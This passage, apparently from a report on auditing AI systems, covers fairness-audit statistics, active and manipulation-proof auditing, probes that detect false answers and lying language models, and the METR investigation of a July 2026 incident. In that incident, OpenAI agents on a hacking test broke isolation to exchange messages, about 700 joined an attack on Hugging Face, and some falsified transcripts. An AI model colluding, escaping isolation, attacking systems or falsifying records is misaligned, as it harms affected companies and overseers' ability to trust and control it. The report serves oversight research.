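For parity gaps, the measure was the mean absolute error. If the true gaps at two lenders are 0.10 and 0.15 and an auditor estimates 0.12 and 0.20, the errors are 0.02 and 0.05, and their mean is 0.035. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least about 10,000 parameters. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense, because a parity gap is a difference between average outputs, which an auditor can observe without looking inside the model.

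The other two tasks used AUROC, which for lies is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

To simulate false answers, the researchers had a developer respond to some queries with the model's output for a different input. At the lender, this would mean reporting one applicant's decision as another's. With access only to decisions, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.50, equivalent to guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, access to the score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06 and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Full access therefore gave an average of about 0.69, which is still far from reliable. That average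 includes probes with only one query per model, and results improved up to about 100 queries.

Detection also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In the main experiment, the developer substituted inputs about which the model was similarly confident. When the researchers instead substituted the most similar input with the opposite decision, its score tended to be close to the cut-off, so the scores alone were enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly.

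For lie detection, the language models were told either to be truthful or to deceive, then judged whether simple statements were true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. Access to one of the language model's hidden layers raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer reached 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, a probe reached 0.86 from the text alone and 0.90 when it also had information about the probability of each word in the reply. With 3,000 transcripts and a hidden layer, the AUROC was 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

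The averages of 0.92 and 0.90 hide large differences between the models:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 |

The hidden layer's whole advantage comes from Qwen. Without Qwen, the larger set of transcripts would score slightly higher, at 0.910 against 0.905. A regulator therefore can't work out from one model how much access to demand for another.

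Detection was much worse on new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on others, such as a model claiming not to know an answer when the user had stated a harmful purpose. On one new kind, the results for Llama and Mistral were no better than guessing. For probes with access to hidden layers, extra transcripts made the results on new lies slightly worse on average. A likely reason is that the training lies followed an instruction to deceive, and the probe may have learned to recognise traces of that instruction in the activations instead of the lie itself.

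A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 can still raise many false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, then 100,000 replies contain 100 lies. The probe flags 90 of them, along with 4,995 honest replies.

### How far the results carry over

The small classifiers had five inputs, compared with the lender's 200, and the researchers generated their data artificially. The result for parity gaps probably carries over, because the precision of an average depends on the number of cases in the sample and hardly at all on the number of inputs. The result for false answers is less certain to carry over, because a probe has to learn how answers depend on inputs to detect a substituted one. With 200 inputs, which can combine in far more ways than five, a hundred queries may be far too few. The simulated developer also supplied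 genuine activations, but for the wrong input. A developer that invented the activations would be harder to catch, unless the auditor could demand a cryptographic proof that the answer was genuine.

The probes also had an advantage that practising auditors lack. The parity-gap probe was trained on 1,155 other classifiers whose gaps were known. No regulator has a thousand comparable lending models with known gaps, so regulators would have to estimate the gap directly from the lender's decisions. But a human auditor can choose each query based on the previous answers, which the probes could not do. The experiment tested access only up to activations, so it did not measure the value of weights, training data or documents.

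The results still suggest that if the lender's regulator wants to compare approval rates between groups, it should press for more queries before asking for the weights. They also suggest that if it suspects the lender of giving false answers to test queries, it should insist on scores and activations, because decisions alone will not be enough.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Limited scope and time can restrict an audit as much as limited access to the model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside investigators could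 learn about it. Two worked for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's plans to prevent another, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The team initially had two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI then invited them back twice, making six days in all.

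The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI's own report describes this model as an internal research prototype not intended for release. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test how the model would have behaved in other circumstances. Data and computing power were much less scarce. The team had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files, and free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

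The investigators did not get a representative set of transcripts until their third visit. On the first two, they worked with about 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to their senders and concluded that the transcripts now covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity there. From the fuller data, they also learned that "PHASEONE", a term in the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one of the main organisers, and not a stage of a project as they had thought.

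The three researchers had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents made mistakes that the team overlooked for some time. The agents doing the analysis also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. All the falsifications the team found were small-scale tests.

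OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that, apart from removals disclosed in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. The newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to make this much detail public. According to Goyal and colleagues, the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents".

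The investigation produced good evidence about what the agents did and how they explained it to themselves. It could not establish why training had produced a model that behaved this way, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to that of staff, would be better able to examine these questions if their terms allowed it.

### Restrictions on platform interfaces

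Researchers working without a firm's invitation depend on the access it gives outsiders. Social media companies used to let them collect posts in bulk through application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to request data automatically. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) traces how four companies restricted research access between 2018 and 2024.

In 2021, academics could collect up to ten million posts a month from Twitter, now X. The company ended that programme in 2023, abolished free access and introduced prices of up to $5,000 a month for a million posts. At that rate, the old academic allowance would cost $50,000 a month. Reddit began charging $0.24 per 1,000 requests, so a project that makes 50 million requests a year would pay about $12,000. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in August 2024 and offered a more restricted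 library to approved researchers. TikTok had no research interface until 2023, and then accepted only some applicants.

For studies of averages, these restrictions limit the amount of data, the resource that mattered most in the parity-gap experiment. But cheap bulk access would not be enough to audit a ranking system, because a collection of posts records what people published but not what the platform showed to whom.

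Burnat and Davidson argue that the companies reduced outside scrutiny as they relied more on AI. They pair eight launches of AI features with restrictions that came at about the same time or within six months. This is weak evidence of a connection, because large platforms launch such features so often that almost any restriction would fall close to one. Their comparison with commercial customers is more informative. All four companies still gave commercial partners extensive access at the end of 2024, so they were evidently able to supply data in bulk.

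The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data from very large platforms through a request by a national regulator. Burnat and Davidson found that the platforms had put little of this into practice by the end of 2024. Reddit was not a designated platform, so researchers could not use this route to obtain its data.

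## Measuring an average with a limited number of queries

A regulator examining the lender will probably start with approval rates, and ask whether the model approves one group of applicants more often than another. The parity gap measures the difference:

G = P(approve | group A) − P(approve | group B)

Here P(approve | group A) is the share of group A's applicants whom the model would approve. If it would approve 50% of men and 45% of women, the gap is five percentage points. A gap does not prove unfair treatment, because the groups may differ in income or debt. The measure is practical because an auditor can calculate it without knowing who would have repaid.

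A two-point gap between two groups' approval rates is more serious when the rates are low. At 50% and 48%, the groups fare almost equally, but at 5% and 3%, one group's chances are 40% lower. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule uses ratios instead of differences, so each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest. A regulator who works with differences needs a smaller margin of error when approvals are rare.

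### The number of queries

The auditor draws n applicants at random from each group, sends their details to the model and subtracts one approval rate from the other. Each answer counts as 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. If the model approves a share p of a group, a single answer has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The two samples are independent, so their variances add up:

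variance of the estimated gap = [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / n

In about 95% of samples, the estimate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap, the standard error being the square root of this variance. Setting that distance equal to the desired margin of error m and solving for n gives:

n = 1.96² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / m²

With approval rates near one half, the bracketed term is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. For a margin of two percentage points, n = 3.8416 × 0.5 / 0.0004 = 4,802 per group. For the two groups, that is 9,604 queries per country and 192,080 for all 20 countries, not counting repeat queries for monthly updates.

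Approval rates near one half require the most queries. With rates of 90% and 85%, 2,089 queries per group would be enough. Halving the margin quadruples the number, so a margin of one point takes 19,208 per group when rates are near one half. Getting a separate answer for each branch multiplies the total by 20. A regulator interested only in the overall gap could spread about 9,604 queries across the 20 countries in proportion to their applicants.

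A sample with a two-point margin of error cannot reliably detect a two-point gap. If the true gap is two points, about half of all samples will give a lower estimate, and the auditor will be unable to rule out a gap of zero. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) therefore starts from the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a gap of a given size. For a power of 80%, its formula replaces 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which raises the sample from 4,802 to about 9,800 queries per group. The margin m becomes the difference between the gap the auditor suspects and the largest gap the regulator tolerates. If the auditor suspects five points and the regulator tolerates two, m is three points, and about 4,360 queries per group are enough.

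Singh and colleagues recommend dividing the queries between groups in proportion to each group's standard deviation, the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the group's approval rate. With approval rates of 50% and 90%, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so the auditor would test five people from the first group for every three from the second. For a margin of error of two percentage points, this takes 6,147 queries, compared with about 6,530 with equal samples.

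Sampling each group separately matters more. If group B makes up a tenth of all applicants, an auditor who draws from everyone at random needs about 48,000 queries to include 4,802 of its members. But separate sampling requires a record of each applicant's group.

Other measures of fairness can require more cases. In the tutorial's example, a model that predicts income, comparing true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many cases as measuring the parity gap. For the lender, the true positive rate would be the approval rate among people who would have repaid, but nobody knows whether the applicants it refused would have done so.

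### Why the number of inputs does not matter, and what does

In the formula, the number of queries depends on the two approval rates and the margin of error, not on how many inputs the model has. The model turns each application into a single yes or no, and the auditor averages those answers. If the model had 2,000 inputs instead of 200, the auditor would still need 4,802 queries per group, just as a pollster does not need a larger sample when voters have more complicated reasons for their choice.

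High dimension makes it harder to find the 4,802 applications. If an auditor filled in the 200 answers at random, the applications would describe people who do not exist, such as a first-time borrower with three earlier defaults.

Even if each answer is as common among invented applicants as among real ones, the estimated parity gap can be wrong. Suppose that 20% of each group rent their home, 20% have moved within the past year, and the model refuses anyone to whom both apply. If none of the renters in group A have moved recently but all of those in group B have, the model refuses nobody in group A and 20% of group B, so the true gap is 20 points. If the auditor invents applicants by drawing the two answers independently, 4% of each invented group will have both, and the estimated gap will approach zero as the number of queries grows. To describe how often each combination of all 200 answers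 occurs, the auditor would in general have to specify 2^200 − 1 probabilities.

The practical solution is to draw from real applications, which already contain the right combinations. Singh and colleagues advise auditors to define the target population first, for example everyone who applies for a loan in the lender's area of operation. If auditors cannot sample that population at random, they should limit their conclusions to the population they did sample. The lender's own files are the obvious source, but the auditor has to make the random selection, and from a list the lender has not trimmed, because extra queries do not correct a skewed list.

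### Letting each answer guide the next query

In active auditing, the auditor uses each answer to choose the next query. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income exceeds a secret cut-off, which has 1,024 possible values. The auditor first tries an income in the middle of the range. The lender's answer shows whether the cut-off is above or below that income, so each query halves the number of possibilities. After ten queries the auditor knows the cut-off and can calculate the parity gap from statistics on the two groups' incomes. Random sampling would take 9,604 queries to estimate the gap to within two percentage points. The auditor can save queries this way only if they know what kind of rule the lender uses.

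*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) develops a general theory of such audits. The auditor knows which class of models the lender's model belongs to, but not which model it is. The class might be all linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve applicants whose total is above a cut-off. The auditor also knows how the inputs are distributed in each group, so the theory covers the number of queries but not the work of finding representative applicants.

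After each answer, the auditor discards every model that would have answered differently. The remaining models form the version space, and its diameter is the difference between the largest and smallest parity gaps among them. When the diameter is at most 2ε, where ε is the permitted error, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint between those two gaps. For example, if four models remain and their gaps range from three to five points, the auditor can report a gap of four points, give or take one, without knowing which model the lender uses.

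The best possible strategy follows from a cost defined for any version space V:

- Cost(V) = 0 if the diameter of V is at most 2ε;
- otherwise, Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V after the model answers y to query x).

The auditor chooses the query x that requires the fewest further queries if the answer y is the least helpful one. Yan and Zhang proved that no strategy without random choices can guarantee success with fewer queries.

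Computing this minimum number of queries requires considering every possible sequence of queries and answers. The problem is closely related to finding the decision tree with the fewest levels, which is known to be hard. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can approximate the minimum to within a factor of 0.3 × ln|H|, where |H| is the number of models in the class. For a million models, that factor is about four.

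Their practical substitute keeps a provisional guess at the lender's model. It looks for two models that agree with the guess on every query so far but have very different parity gaps, and adds queries on which at least one of them disagrees with the guess. If the lender's answers contradict the guess, the auditor corrects it. If they confirm it and no such pair remains, the audit is finished. The costs of the different strategies compare as follows, leaving out constant factors:

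| Strategy | Queries | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of the current model | 1/ε² | None on the type of model |
| Optimal strategy without random choices | Cost(H) | Known class; intractable to compute |
| Practical substitute | Cost(H) × the number of wrong guesses × logarithmic factors | Known class; repeated model training |
| Best strategy for linear models | The smaller of d and 1/ε², × logarithmic factors | d numerical inputs that follow a bell curve in each group |

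For a linear model with 200 numerical inputs and a margin of two points, the paper's formula gives about 7,100 queries per group for the active method, compared with 4,802 for random sampling. The last row omits some of the formula's factors, so comparing it with 1/ε², which is 2,500 at this margin, makes the active method look better than it is. For a margin of one point, the active method needs about 7,500 queries and random sampling 19,208. The active method therefore needs fewer queries only when the regulator wants a precise answer, although its guarantee is also firmer than 95% confidence. Some of its queries describe applicants tens of millions of standard deviations from the average, which a real application form would reject.

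Flexible model classes give an auditor less structure to exploit. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a class's models can label in every possible way. Yan and Zhang proved that if the VC dimension is at least 1,600 and well above 1/ε², there are populations for which every strategy needs on the order of 1/ε² queries. For those populations, random sampling is close to the best an auditor can do.

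An auditor who narrows down the class far enough also ends up with a copy of the lender's model. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) propose a method that reveals less. The auditor submits one applicant from each group and learns only how the decisions compare. With two groups, the answer is +1 if the model approves only the first applicant, −1 if it approves only the second, and 0 if it treats them alike. The average of these answers is the parity gap.

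With random sampling, this loses no precision, because 4,802 pairs contain the same 9,604 applicants and give the same margin of error. An active version can need far fewer pairs if the model class allows only simple patterns of comparison. The number needed then grows roughly with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². For an ε of two percentage points, that means 50 instead of 2,500, again before constant factors. But the auditor must know the model class, and most of the answers must be honest.

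### When the model can change after the audit

A correct estimate can become useless if the lender then changes the model. Yan and Zhang therefore also considered a stricter goal, which they call manipulation-proofness. An audit is manipulation-proof if, after the lender switches to any other model in the class that gives the same answers to the audited queries, the estimate is still within ε of the new model's true gap.

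Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that for sufficiently flexible models no strategy does better at this than random sampling. Their theorem, headed "No need to aim", rests on several assumptions. There is a finite set of possible applicants in two groups, and the auditor knows everyone's group. The model answers yes or no, and answers honestly during the audit. Its class can fit any labelling, meaning that for every way of distributing approvals and refusals among the applicants, some model in the class produces exactly that result. The range of parity gaps still possible after the audit is then:

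diameter = 2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)

The lender has about 50,000 applicants a year in each country. If each group has 25,000 applicants and the auditor tests 4,802 from each, the tested share of each group is 19.2% and the diameter is 1.616. If the model approved half of those tested in each group, the gap after a switch could be anything from −81 to +81 points. To limit the error to two points either way, the auditor would have to test 98% of all applicants.

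In the proof, every model the lender may switch to gives the same answers for the tested applicants. Among these models, one approves all the untested members of group A and refuses all those of group B, and another does the opposite. These two models set the limits of the range. The auditor cannot infer one applicant's answer from another's, so only the number tested in each group matters, and a random sample with the same numbers does as well as the most carefully chosen one.

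An auditor who does not know the class of model is in the same position, because the model could then be following any rule. This is a reason to require the lender to disclose the class, although disclosure helps little if the class is very flexible.

Few real models can fit every possible labelling, so Godinot and colleagues also studied weaker ones. One was a "dictionary" that stores the answers for a limited number of cases and returns "no" for all others. When there were 1,000 cases, of which the audit queried 100 and the dictionary could store more than 700, the best choice of queries did no better than a random one. They extended the argument to models that fit any training set up to a certain size and still predict well elsewhere. That result gives only a lower limit on the remaining range, so it is weaker evidence that no method can beat random sampling.

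The experiments covered 500 settings of four common types of model and audited 10% of the cases. On the two larger datasets, the parity gap of linear models could hardly change after the audit. On two of the three datasets, the diameter for the most flexible models came close to its maximum of 2. A lender's choice of model therefore affects how reliable an audit's result still is a month later.

The theorem concerns only what may happen after a switch, so it leaves open whether an active auditor can measure the present model with fewer queries. It also assumes that the auditor has only the model's answers. A regulator who can inspect the model, prevent changes to it or return later with new applicants is in a stronger position, and the paper argues for more than black-box access.

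*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes a further difficulty with manipulation-proofness. Guaranteeing it takes about as many queries as reconstructing the model, so a firm bound by all those answers can hardly change the model at all. A lender that updates its model every month could not work under such a rule. Ajarra and Basu propose that the firm declare the class of models it may switch to, and that the auditor identify the members of that class with the same parity gap. In their tests, 1,000 cases were enough to estimate the gap to within about 2.3 points on one dataset and 0.8 on another. Their approach would allow honest updates, but it would not protect against a firm that switches to a model outside the declared class.

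### An active audit of two language models

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, tested an active method called BAFA on language models. They measured a different gap, the one between two groups' AUROC. In their first case, AUROC reflects how reliably the model scores toxic comments above harmless ones. To calculate the gap, the auditor needs exact scores and must already know which comments are toxic.

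BAFA begins with a small sample balanced across groups and labels. It then trains two versions of BERT, a small language model, to reproduce the scores received so far. One version has the largest AUROC gap BAFA can find that is compatible with those scores, and the other has the smallest. The true gap should lie between the two, and BAFA uses the midpoint as its estimate. It next queries the texts on which the two versions disagree most.

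The first case used about 50,000 online comments and a hate-speech detector into which the researchers had deliberately introduced a gap of about 0.14. The second used about 50,000 short biographies and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which classified each person as a professor or not. The gap between men and women in this case, which nobody had deliberately introduced, was between 0.02 and 0.045. The researchers ran each method 20 times and counted the queries it needed to bring its average error below 0.05 and below 0.02.

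| Method | Comments, error 0.05 | Comments, error 0.02 | Biographies, error 0.05 | Biographies, error 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAFA, choosing by disagreement | 80 | 144 | 148 | 340 |
| BAFA, with Bayesian optimisation | 132 | 256 | 180 | 356 |
| BAFA's estimate, but random queries balanced by group | 137 | 457 | 210 | 512 |
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 356 | 1,204 | 100 | 772 |
| Random sampling balanced by group | 452 | 5,956 | 212 | 1,748 |
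| Sampling weighted towards uncertain scores | 932 | 8,436 | 356 | 5,396 |

At the stricter threshold, BAFA needed 41 times fewer queries than balanced random sampling for the comments, and five times fewer for the biographies. Much of the improvement came from the two BERT models, which cut the number of queries for the comments from 5,956 to 457 even when the queries were chosen at random. The ratios are approximate; the 95% interval for balanced sampling of the comments, for example, ran from 1,268 to 7,652 queries.

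The results for the biographies at an error of 0.05 mean little, because the true gap was smaller than 0.05 and an auditor who reported zero without sending any queries would have met the target. BAFA was less accurate than random sampling during the first 100 to 120 queries on the biographies.

The researchers could count the queries needed because they knew the true gap, but a real auditor would have to rely on BAFA's interval to decide when to stop. For the comments, the interval contained the true gap 95.4% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the version of the method. For the biographies, it did so only 33% to 37% of the time, although it missed by about 0.01 on average. Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between BERT and the much larger model under audit, and warn against treating such intervals as guarantees. Random sampling does not have this problem because its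 margin of error is calculated without imitating the model.

BAFA uses fewer queries but more computing. The 196 experimental runs took 828 hours on graphics processors, or more than four hours per run on average. BAFA also assumes that somebody has already labelled the whole collection of texts, so it does not reduce the work of labelling.

These savings are consistent with the theorem of Godinot and colleagues, because BAFA measures a model that stays the same, while the theorem concerns a firm that may change everything except its audited answers. BAFA also benefits because similar texts tend to receive similar scores, so BERT can learn from a few hundred answers roughly how the model will treat the rest. In the theorem's class of models, the answers to tested cases cannot be used to predict the others. An audit that needs fewer queries is easier to evade afterwards, since a firm free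 to switch to such a model would have to preserve only the audited answers. After an audit of 144 comments, it could change almost 50,000 others.

For the invented lender, 9,604 applications per country would fit in one batch file, so the regulator has little reason to give up a reliable margin of error for a shorter file. Active auditing is more useful to outsiders who pay for each query or face a daily limit. They could use some of their queries for a random sample, to check whether the active method's interval is plausible.

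## Finding harm in small groups and rare cases

A lender can approve men and women at the same rate, and younger and older applicants at the same rate, and still refuse every older woman. Suppose the four combinations of sex and age are equally common, and the lender approves all older men and younger women but nobody else. Each sex and each age group then has an approval rate of 50%. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) gave a similar example with race and sex in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They also found such gaps after applying standard machine-learning methods to real data.

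To rule out hidden gaps of this kind, an auditor has to check combinations of attributes. With ten yes-or-no attributes, the auditor can require, exclude or ignore each one when defining a group, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 possible groupings. Many of these groups have few members, and testing so many groups produces false alarms.

### Thin data and false alarms

Suppose the lender has 50,000 applicants a year in one country, and each attribute independently splits them in half. A group that fixes three attributes then has 6,250 members, and a group that fixes all ten has about 49. Only 1,161 of the groups fix three attributes or fewer. The other 98% have fewer than the 4,802 applicants needed for a two-point margin of error. For a group of 49, the margin of error for the approval rate is 14 points.

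Some groups are so small that even the worst possible result is not statistically significant. If an unbiased lender refuses half of all applicants, the chance that it refuses all four members of a group is 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With five members, the chance is 3.1%. If the lender refuses 80% of all applicants, a group needs at least 14 members, all of them refused, for the chance to fall below 5%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows where this limit falls for a range of group sizes and refusal rates. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit tool for models that predict patients' risks, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them. Its documentation warns that too little data is not evidence of equal treatment.

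False alarms are a problem even when every group is large enough to test. At the 5% threshold, an auditor who tested all 59,049 groupings of a perfectly fair lender's applicants would flag about 2,950 of them by chance.

An auditor who tests many groups can limit false alarms by using a stricter threshold. Suppose an auditor tests ten groups and calculates a p-value for each, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the model treated the group like everyone else. The four smallest are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05. With a threshold of 0.05, the auditor would flag four groups. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so only the group with 0.001 falls below the new threshold of 0.005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the ten tests at 5% or less.

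The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which *KAISEN* uses, is more lenient. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.005, the second smallest with 0.010, the third with 0.015, the fourth with 0.020 and so on. It then flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold, which here means three groups. On average, no more than 5% of the flags will be false, provided the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. Groups that overlap, such as women and older women, may not meet that condition. A stricter version that doesn't need this condition divides each threshold by about 2.9 for ten tests and 11.6 for 59,049.

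Applying the Bonferroni correction for all 59,049 groupings raises the sample needed for a two-point margin from 4,802 to about 30,300 per group. Testing fewer groups requires a smaller sample. An auditor can name the groups of concern in advance, or search one half of the data for the worst-treated group and test only that group on the other half. The second half needs no correction because it is used for only one test.

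A flagged combination may also reflect only the effects of its separate attributes. If a model takes five points off women's scores and five off older people's, older women lose ten points without any special treatment of the combination. A ten-point penalty on the combination itself would harm them equally but need a different remedy. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) proposes a test that predicts each group's result from its separate attributes and then looks for departures from that prediction. On artificial data, a standard test wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 groups per dataset. The new test wrongly flagged 0.09 and still found 84% of the combined effects the researchers had planted. In audits of language models, the standard test flagged 7.1% of 738 groups and the new one 3.0%.

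### Searching for the worst-treated group

Kearns and colleagues measure how badly a model treats a group g by multiplying two numbers:

weighted gap = α(g) × β(g)

α is the group's share of all applicants, and β is the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. If a fifth of applicants belong to a group with an approval rate of 30%, and the overall rate is 50%, the weighted gap, α × β, is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A model is fair by this definition if no group in a chosen family has a weighted gap above a fixed limit.

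The weighting allows an auditor to estimate the gaps of all groups from one dataset of reasonable size. The amount of data needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from ten attributes to twenty raises the number of groupings from 59,049 to 3.5 billion but only about doubles the data needed. *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a software toolkit that searches for biased subgroups, offers a measure with the same property. But a group with 0.1% of the applicants can never have a weighted gap above 0.001, even if the model refuses all its members, so a regulator who is worried about such a group has to examine it separately.

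Computing time is the greater obstacle. A computer can check 59,049 groupings quickly, but 50 attributes allow about 7 × 10^23, which would take about 23 million years to check at a billion per second. Kearns and colleagues showed that the audit is equivalent to a known learning problem, and so proved that no shortcut works in every case.

In that problem, the auditor tries to predict the lender's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the auditor predicts that the lender refuses everyone in the group with the 30% approval rate and approves everyone else, the prediction is right for 70% of the group and 55% of the others. That is 58% of all applicants, compared with 50% for guessing. Every group with a large weighted gap provides a rule that beats guessing. Conversely, every rule that clearly beats guessing leads to a group that is treated badly or unusually well, which is either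 the people the rule singles out or everyone else.

Finding such a rule when none fits perfectly is called weak agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, for some populations no method can always do this in a practical amount of time. This is true even for simple families of groups, such as those defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes or by a weighted sum of attributes.

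The equivalence also helps auditors, because it holds for each dataset separately. Common techniques such as logistic regression often find good predictors for problems that are hard in theory, and wherever they do, an auditor can use them to find badly treated groups. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for such groups in a dataset on communities and crime, among all the groups that a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes can define.

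An auditor can confirm a group found in this way by measuring its approval rate on fresh data. A search that finds no such group is weaker evidence, since the method may have missed one. The auditor also needs to limit which groups the search considers because, as Kearns and colleagues observe, any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong.

A regulator also cannot rely on a firm's assurance that it trained its model to be fair. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that a 2019 follow-up to the Kearns paper found that common fairness methods often equalised results for single attributes but left substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

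### Bias probes for several groups

In Ajarra and Basu's bias probes, an auditor submits one applicant from each group and learns only how the decisions compare. The probes also work for more than two groups. With four groups, each query contains four applicants and yields six comparisons. The auditor looks for the largest gap between any two groups.

ALeBi narrows down the possible patterns of comparisons much as Yan and Zhang's method narrows down the possible models. It draws sets of applicants at random and submits a set only if the remaining patterns imply different answers. The report can also show where a gap is concentrated, for example how the comparison between men and women varies with income.

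The number of queries an auditor needs depends on how many isolated exceptions the model class can contain. Suppose that, for each of 500 sets of applicants, the class includes a pattern that differs from a common baseline only on that set. The auditor can rule out each exception only by submitting that exact set. The largest number of such sets is the multi-star number, s. If the auditor accepts an error of ε, every method needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of s or 1/ε queries, whichever is smaller. A second measure of the class's flexibility can raise this minimum. The minimum applies to learning the whole pattern of comparisons. Different patterns can have the same parity gap, so an auditor who wants only the gap may need fewer queries.

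Ajarra and Basu tested ALeBi on data about reoffending, credit and students, with linear models, random forests and neural networks. After 1,000 queries, its error was generally much smaller than direct sampling's. A method that reconstructed the whole model could do even better, with almost no error, when the true model was among its candidates. On the reoffending data, the gaps were larger among people with several previous arrests.

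They also simulated a firm that falsifies answers to hide a gap. Their defence is to submit many similar sets of applicants and take the most common answer. When each answer had a 40% chance of being attacked, the error with this defence rose only from 0.019 to 0.021 for one model, while the error of the reconstruction method rose from 0 to 0.074. But by the paper's formula, a defended audit that needs 100 answers and accepts a 5% chance of failure would have to repeat each query 415 times, even if similar applicants always receive the same decision.

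Bias probes work best with a few groups that do not overlap. To compare all 1,024 complete combinations of ten attributes, an auditor would have to put 1,024 applicants into every query.

### How many clean tests a rare failure requires

Some harms are rare for everyone. If a system fails with probability p in each test and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

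(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. The result, known as the rule of three, is that after n tests with no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to work published in 1934 and 1983.

Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes three million tests without a failure. At a billion uses a day, a system that passes could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. If one of the tests fails, the auditor needs about 4.7 million in total to support the same claim. A system that fails once in two million uses meets the standard, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through three million tests without a failure.

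The number of tests required also depends on the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that regulators certify failure rates with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, and acknowledges that this may reject safe systems. In its standard form, the inequality would require about 1.5 trillion tests without a failure where the rule of three requires three million.

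The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble actual use. It also requires the number of tests and failures, which published results do not always include. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0% may be a rounded number. It could mean 4,000 failures in a million tests, or no failures in 20 tests, which leaves a true rate of 14% plausible.

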